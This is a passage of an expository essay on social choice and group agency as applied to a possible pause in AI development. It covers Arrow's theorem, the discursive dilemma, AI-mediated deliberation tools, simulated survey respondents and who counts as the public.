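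The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Ordering:** the collective result ranks all the options, without cycles.
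- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Head-to-head majority voting fails the ordering condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count fails independence. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, six of the 35 who most want to pause alone decide that a treaty would be worse than continuing. Continuing gains six points and overtakes pausing alone, by 103 to 102, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether pausing alone is better than continuing.

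The theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings works for every possible set of preferences. The preferences that make a rule fail may not occur in practice, so the theorem doesn't show that every collective ranking is arbitrary. When the AI Policy Institute compared three policies in pairs, safety rules beat both a temporary ban and no regulation, so they were the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle.

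Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask people how strongly they feel about each option, since his conditions concern only rankings. But a rule that adds up ratings assumes that one person's eight out of ten means the same as another's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call that assumption questionable and warn that people could gain influence by overstating how much they like or dislike an option.

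### Reasons that point one way and conclusions that point the other

A different problem arises when pollsters ask people for their reasons as well as their conclusions. Suppose everyone agrees that a pause makes sense only if advanced AI is dangerous and rival countries would also honour the pause. Suppose too that opinion divides into three equal groups.

| Group | Is AI dangerous? | Would rivals honour a pause? | Should we pause? |
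|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust rivals | Yes | No | No |
| Doubt the danger | No | Yes | No |
| Accept both premises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each person's view is consistent. A campaigner could truthfully report that most people accept each of the two reasons for a pause, and an opponent could truthfully report that most people reject a pause. If two thirds of people accept each reason, the share who accept both could be anywhere from one third to two thirds, so polling on each reason separately doesn't show whether a majority accepts both.

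Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma and give a more extreme case. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise has the support of two employees, but all three reject the purchase.

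List and Pettit proved that no procedure can avoid the dilemma in every case if it accepts any combination of rational individual judgements (universal domain), treats all people alike (anonymity), and treats all propositions alike, deciding each one only from people's judgements about it (systematicity). The theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. Such a procedure can't guarantee collective judgements that are complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgements). List and Pettit compare this theorem with Arrow's in their sequel, *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004), and find that the two are related, though neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

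A group can avoid this inconsistency by giving up one of the requirements. It can vote only on the premises and accept what follows, which in the example means a pause. It can let an authority, such as a board of directors, resolve conflicts. Or it can leave some questions undecided by adopting only propositions that a large majority supports. With three propositions, as in the table, List and Pettit's threshold is more than two thirds. Any three majorities of that size share at least one person, whose views are consistent, so the propositions the group adopts are consistent too. But each majority in the example is exactly two thirds, so the group would take no position on any of the three.

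Voting on premises suits a body that has to justify its decisions, such as a regulator or an assembly that writes a report. But the members must first agree on which propositions are the premises. One person may conclude that a pause is needed because AI is dangerous, while another is so sure a pause would be a disaster that they conclude the danger can't be that great. Voting directly on the conclusion avoids that dispute and gives people a direct say in what happens to them, but the group may be unable to explain its decision.

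List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the dilemma disappears if people can be arranged from left to right so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority's views are then those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. The three groups in the table can't line up like this, because each would have to stand at an end. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring people closer to such an arrangement, but they note that its effect on convergence is open to doubt.

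### Software that looks for common ground

Rankings and yes-or-no votes require somebody to write the options beforehand. Pol.is, a platform that Colin Megill launched in 2014, lets participants write them. They submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software sorts people into groups who voted alike, and can then highlight statements likely to win approval in every group. Taiwan used Pol.is to gather public views on how to regulate Uber.

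Revel and Pénigaud use the term "bridging hypothesis" for the assumption that a statement is representative if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. In one of their examples, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of statement B. A bridging rule based on support in the less supportive party ranks B higher, with 30% to A's 10%. If the parties are the same size, though, A has 45% support overall and B has about 33%. Bridging can therefore favour a statement that most people in each party don't endorse over one with more supporters.

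X, the social network, uses a version of bridging in Community Notes, which lets users add fact-checking notes to posts and rate other users' notes. The algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

rating = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where *m* is a constant, *iᵤ* reflects how generously the user rates notes in general and *iₙ* is the note's helpfulness score. The last term captures how well the user's viewpoint, *fᵤ*, matches the note's slant, *fₙ*. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the ratings it has, and favours notes with a high *iₙ*.

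Suppose 80% of raters have viewpoint +1 and 20% have viewpoint −1, and set the other terms to zero. If everyone in the majority rates a note 1 and everyone in the minority rates it 0, the values that fit are *iₙ* = 0.5 and *fₙ* = 0.5. A second note that everyone rates 0.7 has *iₙ* = 0.7 and no slant (*fₙ* = 0). The second note ranks higher, even though the first has a higher average rating, 0.8. This makes sense for fact-checks, since a majority shouldn't be able to approve a note just because it flatters them. It is harder to defend for policies, since 80% support is usually a reason to adopt a policy.

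Most people vote on only a few statements, so the table is mostly empty. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, predicts the missing votes with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%. Some of the agreement it finds therefore comes from predicted votes rather than votes people cast. The Global Dialogues on AI also use bridging, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*.

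Software can also report several views instead of one. Revel and Pénigaud describe a method called generative social choice, in which a language model drafts a list of statements so that every large enough group with a shared view gets one it supports. If the list has *k* statements, a group is large enough when it contains at least one person in *k*. Given Quinnipiac's figures, a list of four statements would have to represent both those who want to stop and those who want to slow down. A list of five would also have to represent the remaining 23%, if they agreed with one another. Readers would see the disagreement, but a government would still have to choose which view to follow.

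### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that drafts a joint statement for a group, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

Each member first writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the statement in response, and the members vote again.

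To compare the machine with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator and offered a bonus for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms an experienced mediator.

Discussion through the machine also brought people closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to four people in every 100 switching from the smaller side to the larger. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But it also rose in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come more from mediation than from using a machine to do it.

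Minorities kept some influence over the wording. They made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement. After members criticised that statement, the weight rose to 36%. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran an online assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population. After discussion, the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly didn't hear from experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a well-written statement of false beliefs about AI.

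*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what an endorsement proves. Everyone in a group might accept that "AI should develop safely, under human control" while remaining evenly split on whether to pause development.

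*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. It proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in clusters of ten tables. People could check the statement at every stage, but if each stage simply followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 people could decide the outcome (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). A system that writes compromises should reduce this risk, though nobody has shown by how much.

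Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that outside experiments, AI summaries tend to overstate agreement and leave out uncommon views, and that participants usually can't check how the software handled what they wrote.

### Agents that deliberate for their users

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project, a public website where AI agents take people's place in most of the discussion. Each agent interviews its user, then joins debates on the user's behalf. The agents write and rank statements, and the Schulze method determines the winning statement from their rankings.

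The researchers compared ten ways of producing one statement from the same opinions in ten debates, with two AI models as judges. They conclude that statements that represent participants well tend to be less useful as policy. Asking a language model to "be specific" produced the most practical statements, but the judges disagreed about how well these represented people. One judge chose them over a plain summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%. For the website's own method, the figures were 62% and 93%. Replacing the Schulze method with another rule for combining the same rankings changed the scores only slightly, so the instructions to the model mattered more than the choice of rule.

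The agents' opinions may also reflect the agents themselves more than their users. Opinions written without a fresh interview were more alike than those based on one, and in one debate 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 did. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked at what their agents wrote.

### Simulated publics

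Researchers have even replaced respondents with language models, a method called silicon sampling. In its simplest form, a model receives a description such as "a woman in her thirties with a degree" and answers a survey as if it were that person. Repeating this for thousands of descriptions is far cheaper than interviewing people.

The most-cited evidence in its favour comes from agents based on long interviews with 1,052 people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) appears to have introduced these agents. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), they matched their subjects' answers to a major American survey 85% as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, the agents would get 68% right. This method requires interviewing every subject first, which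 removes much of the saving.

Simulations without interviews can come close to real survey totals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that simulated and real answers to opinion surveys differed by about six percentage points on average, meaning that about 6% of answers would have to change for the two to match. The simulation got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time. But on questions held back from training, its error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.6 for assuming that each group answers like the country as a whole. Much of the simulation's apparent accuracy therefore comes from most groups not differing greatly.

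Accuracy also varies between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore that found better results for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than for others, so a simulated public could misrepresent minorities even if its overall figures were right.

Simulated survey answers can also have the right totals even when the simulated people don't resemble real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of 100 answers from two American surveys. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person, then divided the distances for the worst-matched people by the equivalent distances among real people. A perfect simulation would score about 1. On one survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude method that drew each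 answer separately from the real totals scored 1.16, though it had the advantage of using the real respondents' data. More powerful models sometimes did better than the crude method, but none matched a statistical model that also captured how pairs of answers are related.

This weakness matters for combining views because the discursive dilemma depends on which combinations of answers each person gives. A simulation could correctly estimate that two thirds of people think AI is dangerous and that two thirds trust rivals to honour a pause, yet be badly wrong about how many think both. Simulations may help pollsters test a questionnaire before using it, but they are poor evidence of what the public thinks about a new proposal and no evidence that anybody has agreed to it.

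### Who would join a discussion run by AI

Even when real people take part, the use of AI can affect who turns up. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three to AI and three to humans, and asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part.

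Respondents were less interested when AI did the task, by 0.30 points on a scale where the average was about 4, and they also expected a worse discussion. The difference was modest and varied with people's views of AI. The published estimates imply a drop of about 0.47 points among people who saw unusually high risks from AI and 0.13 among those who saw unusually low risks. People who saw large benefits were slightly more interested in the AI version.

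These people were reacting to descriptions, and they might change their minds after trying such a system, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often liked it. But people decide whether to join before they have tried it. In a discussion about the pace of AI development, those most worried about AI are the most likely to stay away, so the result could lean towards faster development even if the software treated every participant fairly.

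### When the choice of rule matters

The choice of rule makes little difference on whether AI is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of Americans said it was, and an answer with more than half of first choices also wins any runoff or head-to-head vote. It would also do well under a bridging rule, since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed. The result is nearly as certain when the options are slowing, stopping and continuing development. If people who favor stopping or continuing have slowing as their second choice, slowing wins under all six rules that gave different results on the treaty, even though fewer than half of adults put it first.

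The rule matters more for detailed proposals, which combine several questions. A bill may specify how long a pause lasts, which systems it covers and whether it depends on China, and people who agree on one of these points may disagree on another. Polls usually ask people for their first choice or whether they support a proposal, so they can't show whether majorities on such proposals form a cycle. Pollsters could find out by asking people to rank realistic alternatives, along with the main reasons for and against them, and publishing the full combinations of answers. Anyone could then apply several rules to the same data. If different rules produced different winners, a politician who claimed public support for one of them would also have to defend the rule that selected it.

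## Whether a public, or humanity, can be a decision-maker

Suppose most people in the world wanted AI development to slow down, and every reasonable rule for aggregating their views gave that result. The claim "humanity wants AI slowed" could then mean that most people want this, each perhaps without knowing what anyone else thinks. It could also mean that people want it together, with each person knowing that the others want it and counting on them to help bring it about. Or it could mean that a body called humanity has considered the matter and decided.

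Polls can only support claims about what most people want. Someone can tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly without knowing that most of the sample agrees or committing to do anything about it. Readers of the published figure do learn that many others share their view, and a pollster could also ask people what they think others want. But people can know that millions agree with them and still have no plan to act together, let alone a decision that commits them to one.

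### What makes a group an agent

People can act together without forming a lasting organisation. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None can rescue the child alone, but everyone can see that the others want to help and that a human chain would work, so they form one and save the child. People who want AI slowed are not yet in this position, because they have no obvious plan and little assurance that enough others would join one.

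Pettit argues that even the rescuers aren't a group agent, because nothing about the group settles what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A group agent can pursue its goals as circumstances change. According to List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), the members of such a group need shared procedures for forming views, keeping them consistent and acting on them. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) bases this on a general test of agency: an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its goals in line with what it believes. Even a thermostat passes this test, so a group doesn't need a mind like a person's to be an agent.

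| Group | Forming views | Keeping them consistent | Acting on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its board and managers decide | Executives and auditors can catch conflicts | It directs staff and signs contracts |
| State | Its legislature and government decide | Courts and cabinets resolve many conflicts | It passes laws, enforces them and signs treaties |
| Electorate | It votes, but only on what is on the ballot | It has no procedure | It picks officeholders and sometimes settles a referendum |
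| Humanity | It has no procedure | It has no procedure | It has no means of acting as one |

A group needs a procedure for staying consistent because majority votes can commit it to contradictory views, as the discursive dilemma shows. In one remedy Pettit describes, the straw vote, members vote on each issue as it arises and compare the result with what they have already accepted. If the votes conflict, they discuss which one to give up. A company's board could do this in an afternoon, but an electorate could approve a pause on AI in one referendum and subsidies for faster development in the next without anyone having to reconcile the two.

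A company also has people authorised to speak for it. Pettit argues that when one of them announces that the company will slow down, the announcement gives the company that intention, so the company can't later excuse itself by saying it had been mistaken about its intentions. A pollster who reports that Americans want AI slowed, by contrast, is describing opinions that already exist, and may be wrong about them. The AI company staff who asked for a slowdown in July 2026 weren't authorised to speak for their employers, so their letter didn't commit those companies to anything, however many colleagues agreed.

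Members of a group agent have to go along with its procedures knowingly, but not necessarily by free choice. Pettit gives the example of workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. Humanity doesn't meet even this low standard, because it has no procedure for people to go along with. United Nations resolutions come from governments, each of which represents a state.

Whether an electorate can be a decision-maker is more disputed. *The citizenry as a collective agent*, a doctoral thesis, argues that citizens act collectively through a cycle of electing officials, guiding them informally and judging them afterwards. If voters elected legislators who promised a pause in AI development, pressed them to deliver it and removed those who didn't, they would have done much more than answer a survey. In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2021) ask whether a whole people signs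 a treaty when its state does. They suggest that the answer varies between democracies, depending on how much discretion officeholders have and how much the democratic procedure involves deliberation as well as vote-counting. On either view, though, a people acts through its state's institutions, and humanity has no equivalent institutions.

### The general will

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought a people could have a will that differs from the sum of what its members want. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he called the sum of private interests the will of all, and the people's will, which aims at the common good, the general will. He wrote that citizens voting on a law should ask whether it fits the general will rather than whether it suits them, and that those who lose the vote learn they had misjudged the general will.

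People voting in their own interest can produce a different majority than the same people voting for the common good. Suppose 55 citizens out of 100 would gain personally from faster AI development and 45 would lose. If everyone votes from self-interest, faster development wins by 55 to 45. But if 20 of the 55 think a slowdown would be better for the country, and everyone else thinks the common good matches their own interest, a vote on the common good favours slowing by 65 to 35. Poll questions about the pace of AI rarely tell respondents which to consider, so a published majority probably includes both kinds of answer.

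Rousseau also held that a majority can bind everyone else only if they have all first agreed to form one people and to accept majority votes. The world's population has made no such agreement. Even if every adult on Earth voted and 60% chose a pause, the other 40% could fairly object that they had never agreed to be bound by the result.

Later theorists doubted that a general will exists before a vote reveals it. Revel and Pénigaud say that Enlightenment thinkers expected reason to bring people close to agreement, and that more than a century and a half of politics has shown how deep and lasting their disagreements are. The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon describes accounts of the collective will as "fictions" that democracies need to govern themselves. Bernard Manin, who compared polling to direct democracy, held that political decisions get their legitimacy from the process by which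 people form a will, not from a will they already had.

On this view, no collective will exists apart from the procedures that express it. Revel and Pénigaud note that secret and public votes can produce different results, because secrecy protects voters from pressure and publicity makes them answerable for their choice. If a secret vote on a pause passes and a public one fails, there may be no further fact about which result was the people's real will.

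Some claims about the public are still better than others. Revel and Pénigaud want polls and similar tools to serve as a compass for public debate, since these tools respond to real changes in what people think but can be wrong. If polls, assemblies and elections all pointed towards caution, a politician could reasonably say that the public wants caution. Revel and Pénigaud worry about a leader who claims to embody the people's will perfectly, because that leader can silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

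### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Even if everyone agreed about which outcome they wanted, they might not get it. Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing advanced AI, and each must choose whether to slow down or speed up without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how each country rates the outcomes, with A's rating first and 4 as the best.

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
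|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Countries A and B each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if both speed up, so both prefer slowing down together to racing. But if B slows down, A does better by speeding up (4 instead of 3), because it gains a lead. If B speeds up, A also does better by speeding up (2 instead of 1), because it avoids falling behind. B faces the same choice, so both speed up and each gets 2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries would race even if a poll found that every person in both preferred slowing down together.

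An enforceable agreement could change the result. In this example, a country gains 1 point by speeding up, whatever the other does. If the numbers measure how much each country values the outcomes, a penalty deters cheating when

chance of detection × penalty > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 points to deter cheating. States can already impose such penalties on companies within their borders, so a national public can end a race between its own firms by passing a law. But List and Koenig-Archibugi observe in *Can there be a global demos?* (2009) that there are too few mechanisms to stop free-riding between countries.

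The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model, however. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who built it, would rate mutual slowing at 4 and speeding up alone at 3. Neither country would then want to cheat on a partner it trusted, but each would still be afraid of slowing down alone. If *p* is the chance that the other country slows, slowing down is the better choice when

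4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which is true when *p* is more than one half. Each government would need only to think that the other was more likely than not to slow down. Much of the argument over an international pause comes down to which of these tables is closer to the truth. Polls don't show which one the public has in mind, because a question about mutual slowing gets the same answer in both cases. Pollsters would have to ask people to rank all four outcomes.

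Both tables also treat a country as a single player. List thinks this can be justified, because models of the Cold War explained events by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players with goals and beliefs. Moen (2021) objects in *Eliminating Group Agency* that treating groups as agents overlooks the strategic interaction among their members. In an AI race, a company might gain from speeding up even if most of the country's citizens lost, and it could lobby the government to act as if the whole country shared its preferences.

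If the two countries do race, it is hard to say that humanity chose it. The race would result from human choices, as a traffic jam does, but each government would control only its own speed. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, makes a related point about markets, which may bring general prosperity through the interactions of self-interested people, without any collective desire for that result. A harmful result can arise the same way, even when most people would have preferred something else.

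It makes little sense to blame humanity for an AI race, but that needn't excuse those who take part. List contrasts a freak stampede, in which nobody did anything wrong, with the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company's safety standards were very poor, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that a company organised well enough to judge its own actions can itself be responsible. Governments and AI companies are organised in this way, so people can blame them for failing to seek an agreement.

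### Speaking as if humanity were one agent

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case for taking humanity's point of view in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity's future. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose power has grown faster than its wisdom. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Ord looks at humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", and asks whether it shows virtues such as patience and prudence.

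In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) admits that "humanity is not a coherent agent", since people disagree and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he argues that this is true of every collective agent, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He treats humanity as an agent in order to ask what people could achieve if they acted together, and what responsibilities they share.

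This is a good defence of talking about humanity's interests. An infant has interests before it can make decisions, and humanity can have an interest in surviving without having a procedure for choosing how to survive. Someone who thinks only about their own life or country may miss dangers that matter mainly because they threaten everyone. But the comparison with companies is weaker for decisions, because a company's board can settle disagreements and tell the staff what to do, and humanity has no equivalent body.

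A collective decision is even harder to imagine if humanity includes people from every age. Ord estimates that a hundred billion people came before us and nearly eight billion are alive now, so only about 7% of humanity could vote, even leaving out future generations. Someone alive today would have to judge what the rest would have wanted, and supporters and opponents of a pause both already claim to be protecting future generations.

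In a talk in London in 2019, Ord said that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control". He was contrasting it with individual lives, which illness or war can upset at any time, and the greatest risks he describes do come from human activity. But in the race between two countries, people cause all of the danger, and neither country can end it alone. A passage in *Ord on the precipice that faces us* acknowledges that humanity lacks the coordination it needs, but still says "we must act now".

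Sandberg goes further than Ord in treating civilisation as something that can act. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure, highly coordinated across time and space, that changes its surroundings for reasons that persist over long periods. People needn't have explicitly agreed to form it. He grants that the world may not yet be coordinated enough to count, but suggests that a human civilisation in this sense could still emerge. His account therefore gives little support to statements about what humanity has already decided.

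Writing about AI often uses "we" in a similar way. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Its supporters can say that it used "we" to challenge those in power, because it went on to say that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. People whom nobody has consulted can use "we" to demand a say.

Critics say the word hides who is doing what. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied to the letter that AI's harms come from the actions of the people and companies that deploy it, and that regulation should hold the builders accountable. In 2014, the human ecologists Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg had similarly objected to blaming climate change on humankind as a whole. They argued that factory owners, not the human species as a whole, chose to adopt steam power. The "we" in "we are racing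 to build superintelligence" similarly includes billions of people who have no part in the work and no power to stop it.

The word "we" can also hide disagreement. A British campaigner who writes "we want safety first" may be right about Britain but wrong about China, which has about twenty times as many people. Chinese respondents in the seven-country experiment barely favoured safety over innovation.

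Gebru and her colleagues themselves wrote that "we should be building machines that work for us", so the critics evidently don't want to abolish the word "we". A fair test is to replace the word with names. "We should slow down" might become "the American and Chinese governments should make a handful of companies slow down", and readers can then see who would have to act and who might refuse. A sentence isn't yet a proposal if its writer can't name anybody, though it may express a reasonable hope.

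### What humanity would need in order to decide

List and Koenig-Archibugi ask what it would take for the world's population to become a *demos*, a people able to govern itself. In their account, its members must be capable of organising themselves democratically into something that acts like a state, but they don't need to have a state already. This organisation might act like a state only on certain issues, so the account allows for a body that decides only about advanced AI.

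They propose two tests for such a population. Its majority preferences should be coherent, meaning they don't form a cycle. Its members should also agree enough on what the dispute is about to accept a compromise, even if they want different things. Coherence alone isn't enough. In their example, the world splits equally between people who want all countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions, people who want only rich countries to do so, and people who want no cuts. With certain second choices, the majorities form a cycle. If one group then grows to more than half the population, the cycle disappears, but people are as divided as before and may find it no easier to act together.

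AI could fail the second test too. Some people who want it slowed are thinking about jobs, others about extinction, and some who oppose slowing it are thinking mainly about China. Until they agree on what a pause should achieve, any compromise on its length or scope will satisfy few of them.

List and Koenig-Archibugi think such divisions can shrink, and give the International Criminal Court as an example. In the 1990s, some governments wanted a strong, independent court, others wanted one under the control of the UN Security Council, and others wanted a weak court or none. Their likely second choices suggest that, early on, each option could have lost to another in a majority vote. In July 1998, after three years of formal talks, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The chair helped by offering a single package with some concessions. Supporters of the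 court had also spent years persuading other governments, and campaign groups gave small delegations legal advice and free translations.

The example shows that a divided world can sometimes build an institution with real powers. It is less encouraging for AI, because the United States and China both voted against the court. The court could open without them, but a pause on advanced AI would achieve little without the two leading AI powers. List and Koenig-Archibugi used governments' positions as a stand-in for public opinion, which they admit is questionable, so the vote shows agreement among states rather than a decision by the world's people.

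For humanity to decide on a pause, people or their governments would first have to accept a common procedure and agree to follow its results even when they lose. An institution would need the authority to announce the result and settle conflicts between one decision and the next. Inspectors would need to see what companies and governments were building, and penalties would have to be large enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The institution would also need a way to end the pause once the condition for ending it was met.

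A global authority that could stop anyone from building advanced AI would itself be dangerous, because it might be hard to remove if oppressive leaders took control of it. Ord counts a world permanently locked under an oppressive regime among the catastrophes he describes. The authority's founders could reduce that risk by limiting it to AI, making its powers expire unless members renewed them, and letting courts and the public challenge its decisions. But each of those limits would also give a country that wanted to resume the race another way to escape the authority's restrictions.

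## Who belongs to the public and who may speak for it

Before a vote on pausing advanced AI, somebody would have to decide who may take part. The organisers could put that question to a vote too, but they would first have to decide who may vote on it. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded, for that reason, that democratic procedures can't solve it.

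Pollsters also have to decide who belongs to the public when they draw a sample. The choice matters little within the United States, where most people think AI is moving too fast, whether a poll samples registered voters, adult citizens or all adults. It would matter much more in a vote that might include the rest of the world.

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that the great theorists of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who belongs to the people. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had been willing to let every people define itself. Dahl objected that a ruling party could then count only its own members as the people and call its rule democratic. By the same reasoning, an AI company could let its staff vote on whether to build superintelligence and claim that the people had decided.

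### Everyone a decision affects

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. This explains why a town shouldn't decide alone to empty its sewage into a river its neighbours drink from. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to a similar idea in November 2026 when he said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

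In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Otherwise, a person's right to vote could depend on the result. Suppose Congress votes on whether AI companies must compensate foreign workers whose jobs their systems replace. A translator in Kenya would receive money if the proposal passed, but if it failed, her life would go on as before, so the decision arguably wouldn't have affected her and she would have had no claim to a vote. Since lawmakers can put almost anything on the agenda, Goodin's version of the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a say in almost every decision.

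Goodin accepted this conclusion, and suggested that states which can't give outsiders a vote might at least compensate them for harm. Critics think the conclusion shows that the principle is flawed. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already described a woman who receives proposals from four men. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but few people would say the five should vote on whom she marries. An AI company could likewise say that its research is its own business, but the woman takes nothing the men had a right to, whereas a company that exposes people to a risk of death may well do so.

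Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. By that standard, who should decide about AI depends partly on which of its risks the decision is about. If the danger is extinction, every living person could lose their life, which supports something close to equal votes worldwide. A translator has more at stake than a plumber if the danger is unemployment.

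### Everyone under the same law

A rival principle gives a say only to people who must obey the law. Its defenders argue that laws need democratic approval because governments can fine and imprison people who break them. Dahl's own rule in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) was similar. It included all adults subject to the laws, except people passing through and those shown to be mentally incapable. Under this principle, Americans could approve or reject the Sanders and Casar bill without asking anyone else, because it would bind companies and people in the United States.

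This principle produces a fairly clear list of voters, and the people on it have to live with the rules they choose. It works less well when a system built in one country poses risks to everyone. allAfrica (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, when asked at an AI safety summit in Barbados, said an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. The bank's customers could lose their savings, yet they have no vote on the American laws that govern the company.

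A defender of the rival principle can answer that Barbados is free to pass its own laws. Mottley wants her government to buy a company's models only if they come with a "kill switch" that lets it cut off access to them in an emergency. That would help with a product Barbados had bought, but not with an attack from abroad or a superintelligence that escaped human control. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh has argued that a state's border controls coerce people outside it, and that those people can therefore claim a say in the controls. An American ban on exporting AI chips might give foreign buyers a similar claim.

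### Children and people not yet born

Children will live with the results of today's decisions about AI for longer than most voters will. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres complained that AI had reached children before anyone asked what it would do to them. He proposed a pledge that would protect children but give them no say in these decisions. Companies would test systems for child safety before children could use them, keep those systems from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human.

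The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents could cast votes for their children. Suppose 24 of 40 parents and 25 of 60 other adults favour a pause, so it loses by 49 votes to 51. If the parents also cast votes for 30 children and split the same way, they add 18 votes for the pause and 12 against, and it wins by 67 to 63. The extra votes would give more weight to people who care about children, but they would still reflect the parents' opinions.

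Future people can't vote or complain, so somebody else has to speak for them. Wales has a commissioner who reviews how public bodies treat future generations and makes recommendations, but can't overrule anyone. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, researchers asked some residents to discuss local plans as if they were living in 2060, and those residents gave more weight to long-term projects. A similar exercise on AI might improve the discussion without settling it, because participants could plausibly argue for either a pause to prevent extinction or faster work on cures.

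### One person or one state

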